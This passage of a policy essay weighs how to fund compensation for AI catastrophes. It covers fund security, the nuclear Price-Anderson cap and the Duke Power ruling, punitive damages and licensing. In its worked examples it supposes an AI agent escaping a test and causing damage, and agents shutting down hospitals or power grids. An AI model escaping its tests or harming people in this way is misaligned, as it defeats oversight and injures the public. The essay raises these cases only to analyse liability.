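The fund could collect the $20 billion in cash before an accident, rely on retrospective premiums, or require *letters of credit*. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the fund on demand, after which the bank recovers the money from the developer.

Cash is the most expensive to provide. If developers could earn 12 percent on the money in their own businesses and the fund earns 4 percent on government bonds, they give up 8 percent, or $1.6 billion a year. At an assumed fee of 1.5 percent, letters of credit for the whole amount would cost $300 million a year. Retrospective premiums cost almost nothing until somebody has to pay them. The extra cost of cash and bank promises buys protection against several kinds of failure:

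| Weak point | Cash paid in advance | Letters of credit | Retrospective premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a few contributors fails | no loss | the bank pays | the fund loses a large share, or the others pay more |
| All developers lose value at once | safe in government bonds | depends on the banks | several may default together |
| One flaw makes several developers liable | the same sum must cover more claims | the same sum must cover more claims | fewer solvent developers face a larger bill |
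| A new developer joins | expensive to join | the bank may want collateral | cheap to join, but a weak promise |
| A developer publishes its model's weights | the fund can collect before publication | the letter may expire while copies circulate | the developer may have no income to pay from |
| A developer leaves | the fund can keep its money for a set period | the fund can draw the money before the letter expires | the fund must pursue a former member |

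An AI catastrophe could reduce the value of the whole industry. Customers might stop using every developer's models, and investors might refuse to provide new capital. A utility, by contrast, can still sell electricity after an accident at another company's reactor, unless regulators close its own plants. If the liable developer and two others could not pay equal retrospective premiums, the fund would collect only $10 billion of the $20 billion.

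Banks could be in trouble at the same time, because many investors now depend on AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch to the leading AI companies. The fund should accept letters of credit only from several large banks with limited lending to AI companies and data centres. It should keep its cash in government bonds and never accept developers' shares as security.

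The same concern is a good argument for setting some money aside in advance. The paper warns that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew and businesses stopped using AI. A $20 billion fund could not replace that lost output. But insurers and customers might panic less if they knew that victims would be paid and who would pay them.

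**Shared models and suppliers.** Three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. A flaw in one model could cause losses for thousands of customers, and developers that use similar training methods or software could have the same flaw. If a shared flaw bankrupted three of the six developers, the other three would owe $6.7 billion each.

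The law must also specify whether this counts as one accident or three. If it counts as one, all the victims share $20 billion. Counting it as three would triple each developer's equal share to $10 billion and commit the pool to $60 billion just when its members are least able to pay. It would be safer to count losses from one flaw as a single event and require members to refill the fund afterwards.

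Cloud suppliers, which rent computers to developers, create a similar problem because a failure at one could cut off several developers' income at once. Some suppliers are developers themselves or own shares in other developers, so the fund should not treat a supplier's guarantee as independent security.

**New entrants.** If a seventh developer joined on equal terms, it would owe $2.9 billion. Demanding this in cash could keep it out of the market and protect existing companies from competition. Under the average formula, a company with little revenue and modest computing power would owe much less. The fund could also let a new developer build up its cash contribution over several years, with a letter of credit covering the unpaid part. It should not accept an unsecured promise from a company that may soon run out of money.

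**Open-weight developers.** A formula based on revenue would charge almost nothing to a developer that gives its model away, and nobody can recall the copies if the developer later fails to pay. The best time to collect is before publication, when the fund could require a cash deposit based on tests of the model's dangerous abilities. A large deposit would prevent universities and small companies from publishing the most capable models, so the fund should charge nothing for models that pass the tests. The deposit might discourage developers from publishing models that fail, which is part of its purpose.

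A developer may stop training models or move abroad while its old models remain in use. If leaving ended its obligations, a developer that expected trouble would have a good reason to leave. The fund could keep a developer's cash for perhaps ten years after the developer withdrew its last model, and draw on its letter of credit if the bank refused to renew it. The law should also fix each developer's share of the cost as of the day of the accident, so that no developer can avoid paying by leaving afterwards.

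A mixture would handle most of these weak points at a lower cost than cash alone. Suppose the fund held $5 billion in cash and $10 billion in letters of credit, and relied on equal retrospective premiums for the last $5 billion. The yearly cost would be:

0.08 × $5 billion + 0.015 × $10 billion = $550 million

That is about a third of the cost of an all-cash fund and less than 0.3 percent of the developers' combined revenue in the example. If half of the retrospective premiums went unpaid but the banks paid as promised, the fund would have $17.5 billion, compared with $10 billion if it relied on retrospective premiums alone. The fund would also use its cash to pay the first victims before the banks or the other developers had sent anything.

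### What governments have done so far

As of October 2026, no government is known to have enacted or introduced a fund of this kind. China has come closest. In March 2026, four of its government agencies issued guidelines that call for risk reserves to support specialist insurance for AI and other favoured technologies, with pilot zones in three regions. According to CSIS, the purpose is to help Chinese companies adopt these technologies faster. That is a different purpose from making frontier developers pay the victims of a catastrophe.

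The European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in July 2025, leaving victims to rely mostly on national law. In the United States, some people in the industry want a federal backstop, but the legislation CSIS describes deals with other parts of the problem. Illinois requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Connecticut will start licensing organisations that verify AI systems in July 2027. A fund could use the incident reports to set contributions and the licensed organisations to check safeguards.

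CSIS is right that the government should know more about likely losses before it promises public money. A legislature can set the industry's share sooner, because it can base that share on what developers can afford. It could require the $20 billion now and decide on a federal layer later.

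## Judging whether the fund is fair to the people exposed

A $20 billion pool would give the victims of an AI catastrophe a fund to claim from, but people exposed to a danger might reasonably want more than that. They could receive:

- **payment for bearing the risk**, which they would get every year whether or not anything went wrong, like extra wages for a dangerous job
- **a secured claim**, which pays only those who suffer harm
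- **a say** in whether anyone may run the risk at all

Nuclear funds provide the secured claim. The American fund pays for "public liability", which Arceneaux and colleagues define as legal liability resulting from a nuclear incident or a precautionary evacuation. So a family that lives beside a reactor for 40 years without either gets nothing from the fund.

Payment for bearing the risk would probably be small. In the 1970s about 1.5 million people lived within 50 miles of McGuire, a plant with two reactors then under construction in North Carolina. Suppose each reactor had a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that left $183.7 billion of damage uncovered, as in the earlier subsidy example. If all the damage fell on those people, their average expected loss would be:

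2 × 0.00001 × $183.7 billion ÷ 1.5 million ≈ $2.45 a year

Few people who feared the McGuire plant would be satisfied by $2.45. They might distrust the estimate or not want the reactor there at any price. The plant's neighbours had already opposed its construction permit and lost, and they then challenged the liability cap.

### The Duke Power case

In 1973 the Carolina Environmental Study Group, along with a local labour organisation and 40 people who lived near McGuire and a second planned plant, Catawba, sued the federal regulator and the plants' owner, Duke Power. They asked the court to declare the $560 million cap unconstitutional.

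No accident had happened, so the plaintiffs first had to show that the liability cap was already harming them. They argued that Duke would not be building the plants without the cap, and that the plants would warm the lakes where they swam and fished and release small amounts of radiation. Duke's witness testified that he would recommend building even without the Price-Anderson Act, but that several suppliers had told him they would not take part without it. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, district judge McMillan (1977) concluded that Duke probably could not finish or run the plants without the Act.

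McMillan then ruled against the cap for four main reasons:

- The cap had no rational connection to the possible losses. Awards for a single death or injury had exceeded $1 million, and at that rate 560 victims would use up the fund before anyone claimed for property.
- A low cap gave owners less reason to protect the public.
- Victims received nothing of real value in return for losing their right to full damages.
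- Congress wanted nuclear power for the benefit of the whole country, but left the uncovered losses with whoever happened to live under the fallout.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six justices, who reversed the ruling. His reasoning went as follows:

1. The neighbours could sue, because the plants would harm the lakes and would probably not exist without the Act.
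2. The cap was an economic regulation. Courts presume that such laws are valid unless the challenger shows that Congress acted arbitrarily and irrationally.
3. Limiting liability was a rational way to attract private companies. The figure of $560 million was partly arbitrary, but so was any other. A larger loss was extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised to act if one occurred.
4. The cap would not make owners careless, because they still had to satisfy the licensing authorities and an accident could bankrupt them.
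5. The fund, the promise and the waiver of defences were a "reasonably just substitute" for ordinary lawsuits.
6. The aim of encouraging nuclear power justified treating nuclear victims differently from other accident victims.

To get into court, the neighbours had to prove that the plants depended on the cap, which partly hurt their case because it also showed that the cap did what Congress wanted.

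The other three justices would have dismissed the case without deciding whether the cap was valid. In a separate opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens objected to giving legal advice about an accident that might never happen: "We are not statesmen; we are judges." The majority left open whether accident victims could argue that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation under the Tucker Act, which allows such claims against the United States, and no nuclear accident has tested that argument.

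The ruling shows that a cap can be constitutional, but constitutionality is a much lower standard than fairness. Dobbins argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that courts should review laws as specialised as Price-Anderson more strictly. An American court would probably judge an AI cap by the lenient test Burger used, but his fourth reason would be hard to apply because the United States does not license frontier AI models, and a model that shuts down power grids may do no damage to its developer's own property.

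### Testing the exchange

*Judges as Statesmen* (1978), a commentary on the case in the Environmental Law Reporter, lists what victims gained from the Act. The main benefits it lists are a fund that would remain available if the owner went bankrupt and a court's plan for dividing it, so that nobody had to race to sue first.

McMillan thought the waiver of defences added little, because North Carolina's courts already imposed strict liability for blasting and quarrying and would probably do the same for reactors. He also objected that the cap protected owners even after gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. He expected the court's control over payments to delay them, but Burger replied that ordinary lawsuits over a catastrophe would probably take longer.

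Their disagreement depends largely on how likely victims were to win without the Act. Suppose an accident caused $5.6 billion of damage, and the owner could have paid $1 billion from its insurance and other assets. The fund would pay 10 cents per dollar of damage for certain. Without the Act, victims would get about 18 cents if they won and nothing if they lost. On average, the fund is the better deal only if their chance of winning is below:

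$0.56 billion ÷ $1 billion = 56 percent

If McMillan was right about strict liability, their chance was much higher than that, and they lost by the exchange.

The same test gives different results for different AI developers. Suppose a catastrophe causes $200 billion of damage and victims can claim only from a $20 billion fund. If the developer has only $5 billion, victims are better off with the fund even if they would be certain to win in court. If the developer has $400 billion, victims could recover everything by winning, so the fund is better only if their chance of winning is below 10 percent. A cap is therefore hardest to defend as a fair exchange when it protects the richest developers. A secured pool with no cap would not require victims to give up anything.

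### What Congress's promise is worth

Burger counted Congress's promise as part of what victims received. The Environmental Law Reporter's commentary found that Congress meant to commit itself to some kind of help but had not specified how much it would pay or how firm the commitment was. McMillan remarked that "Mr. Micawber would like that idea", referring to the Dickens character who always expects something to turn up. McMillan thought the Constitution required a reasonably certain way to obtain compensation.

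The Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)* summarises the law's present wording as promising "full compensation", but Congress still has not named a source of money.

Suppose an accident causes $100 billion of damage, the industry's fund pays $16.3 billion, and Congress is equally likely to pay the rest or nothing. The average payment is then about 58 cents per dollar of damage. But victims would receive either about 16 cents or the full dollar, so a family deciding whether to rebuild its house could not count on receiving 58 cents.

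Japan's payments after Fukushima are some evidence that governments keep even unfunded promises, but the evacuees also had a legal claim against the plant's owner for all their losses. Americans with losses above the cap would have no such claim against the industry. They would depend mostly on votes in Congress, and they might be a small minority from one state.

An AI statute could make the promise much firmer by naming a default source of money. If the legislature did not approve a compensation plan within, say, 90 days, a surcharge on AI developers' revenue could begin automatically. A later legislature could still repeal the surcharge, but it would have to do so openly, whereas now it can break the promise by doing nothing.

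### Who gains and who pays

When the Supreme Court ruled, the $560 million consisted of $315 million from reactor owners, $140 million from insurers and $105 million from the federal government. In a $5.6 billion accident, that would have covered a tenth of the damage. Unless Congress approved more money, victims would have borne the other $5.04 billion, even though other people would have used most of the electricity.

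McMillan suggested two alternatives. A pool of power companies would charge their shareholders and customers, who profit most directly from nuclear power. Payment from the federal treasury would spread the loss across everyone who benefits from a larger power supply. Congress had already created an industry pool in 1975, while his case was in progress, but kept the cap.

An AI statute could distribute a $200 billion loss in similar ways. Suppose developers have a $20 billion pool, and the one responsible could pay another $100 billion from its own assets. In billions of dollars, each group would bear:

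| Arrangement | Developers and their insurers | Taxpayers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $20 billion, no public money | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Cap of $20 billion, state pays the rest | 20 | 180 | 0 |
| No cap, no public money | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| No cap, state pays the rest | 120 | 80 | 0 |

The first arrangement is the least fair because it leaves most of the loss with people who did not cause it and may have gained little from AI. The second protects them but costs taxpayers $100 billion that the developer could have paid. The last protects victims at a lower cost to taxpayers and is the easiest to defend.

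The developers' column combines costs that fall on shareholders with costs that fall on users. If every developer has to pay into a pool, users will probably bear much of the cost through higher prices. A judgment against one developer falls mainly on its shareholders, because customers can switch to a rival if it raises prices. Charging users is reasonable insofar as they benefit from AI, but they usually cannot tell how dangerous a model is. Shareholders can at least choose directors who take safety seriously, so they should be the first to bear losses that exceed the pool.

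### People who never agreed to the cap

McMillan rejected a comparison with air travel, where an international treaty limited what passengers could recover. A passenger can stay at home, but the neighbour of a nuclear plant "has no option at all". Someone who has never used AI is in the same position as the neighbour if an AI agent shuts down their local hospital.

Lawyers sometimes justify strict liability by pointing out that a risk is not mutual. Two motorists endanger each other about equally, whereas a frontier developer may endanger a farmer who poses no danger to it. Trout uses this argument to support strict liability for developers, but also favours a cap. The argument does not justify leaving the farmer to bear losses above that cap. She may benefit from cheaper goods or better medicines, which is some reason to accept a limit. This reason is weak for people who have no access to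 AI, and weaker still for those who have lost their jobs to it.

People abroad also cannot vote for the legislature that sets the cap. If a developer had few assets in Kenya and American courts refused to enforce Kenyan awards above the cap, the cap would in practice limit what Kenyan victims could collect.

A treaty improves on this, because each government can bargain before it accepts a limit. The United States gave notice in 1965 that it would leave the air treaty, according to McMillan's summary of the plaintiffs' argument. It withdrew the notice a year later, after the limit for American passengers had risen from about $8,500 to $75,000. A small country that needs access to foreign AI models would have much less bargaining power.

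A liability cap that a country sets on its own should not bind people in countries that have not accepted it by treaty. Those people could choose between an award from the fund and a lawsuit for their full losses. The developer could then owe more, but its insurers could still limit their coverage.

### Losses that money cannot repair

Compensation works best for things people can replace. After a death, the money goes to relatives, and the person who suffered the greatest loss receives nothing.

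The monetary value officials put on lives reflects how people trade money for small risks of death. If people will accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $500, dividing the payment by the risk gives a value of $5 million per life. This figure can make death look like any other insured loss, but it does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $5 million.

At $5 million per death, a $20 billion fund would run out after 4,000 deaths. A larger fund could cover more, but no fund could pay out after a catastrophe that killed most people or destroyed the courts and the banking system. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against such risks. Any payment meant to discourage such a catastrophe therefore has to be made before it happens.

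### Weil's punitive damages

Weil's 2024 proposal, as Trout summarises it, would collect this payment while developers and courts still exist, through *punitive damages* for smaller accidents that are correlated with the uninsurable risk. Courts award these damages on top of compensation, usually to punish especially bad conduct.

A made-up example shows how this would work. Suppose a new AI agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $1 billion. The same weakness gives it a 1-in-10 chance of first escaping a test and doing $50 million of damage. If the escape happens, the court adds punitive damages of:

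$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion

Before releasing the agent, the developer now expects to pay 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion, in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. Suppose a $200 million precaution would halve both risks. With ordinary damages, the precaution would save the developer only $2.5 million on average, so the developer would skip it. Punitive damages raise that average saving to about $500 million, so the developer would take the precaution.

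Trout raises four objections:

- **The law.** This would be a new use of punitive damages, and it might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. In the example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation.
- **Finding the right accidents.** Harms that reveal an uninsurable risk may be hard to identify, and a catastrophe could come without any warning.
- **Estimating the connection.** Juries' guesses would vary widely from case to case. If the jury thought the catastrophe ten times as likely, the award would be $100 billion.
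- **The signal to developers.** An occasional huge award would not make clear which dangers a developer should reduce.

More seriously, punitive damages could reward a developer for preventing the small accidents that serve as warnings, even if the risk of catastrophe stays the same. Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on a filter that prevents nine out of ten small escapes but does nothing about the catastrophe. The filter reduces the developer's expected punitive damages by $900 million, while the public's expected loss from the catastrophe stays at $1 billion. To avoid this, courts would have to show that an accident and the feared catastrophe had the same underlying cause, and that preventing one would help prevent the other.

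Trout prefers his fee on training runs, but that also depends on guesses about the probability of catastrophe. A court would at least examine a real failure by a particular developer. The two methods could work together if the agency setting the fee raised it for a developer whose accidents revealed a dangerous weakness.

If a legislature adopted Weil's proposal, it should keep the punitive damages separate from the compensation fund's other obligations. Other developers should not pay them through the pool, because the award would then barely affect the developer it was meant to deter. The money also need not go to the victim of the small accident, who would otherwise collect $10 billion for a $50 million loss.

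### Licensing or prohibition

Some critics think charging for such risks is the wrong approach. An October 2026 article in Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. For a catastrophe that nobody can repair, it proposes licensing, independent testing before release, and the legal power to stop a developer. The author still wants compensation funds for other harms, and would require licensed developers to carry insurance and pay into such funds.

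Anthropic's planned share offering prompted the article, which objects that the company warns investors about catastrophic risks while the public bears them "without ever having been asked". It also reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it under contracts it cannot cancel. If six developers split a $20 billion pool equally, each would contribute $3.3 billion, or 0.6 percent of that commitment. A contribution this small would give a company little reason to stop a training run, but a regulator could order it to stop.

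For the largest risks, charging developers a fee equal to the full expected harm could amount to a ban. Suppose a training run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 800,000, so at $5 million per death the fee would be $4 trillion, more than any developer could pay. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, the fee would be only $400 million. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose between these fees.

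A licensing agency would know no more about the probability, but it would not have to set a price. It could refuse permission until the developer produced good evidence that the model was safe. It could also be wrong or give in to industry pressure, and its refusal would not stop developers in other countries. The article's answer to that last problem is an international agreement, with governments verifying compliance by monitoring advanced chips and large data centres.

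Trout and the critics disagree less than it may seem, because he does not claim that insurance can replace regulation. The nuclear precedent also combines insurance with regulation. Congress already required reactor owners to have a federal licence when it created the compensation fund, and Burger relied on licensing when he rejected the argument that the cap would make owners careless. An AI fund without licensing would leave out the regulatory part of that arrangement.

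A fund could still make legislators think they had dealt with risks it could never pay for. The Duke Power ruling is a reason to take this danger seriously, because the Court treated an unfunded promise as part of a fair substitute for full damages. A statute could guard against this by stating which losses the fund cannot cover and that paying into it does not give a developer permission to train or release a model. That permission should require a separate public decision, with hearings at which people outside the industry can object. Neighbours of the McGuire nuclear plant were able to challenge its construction permit, although they lost.
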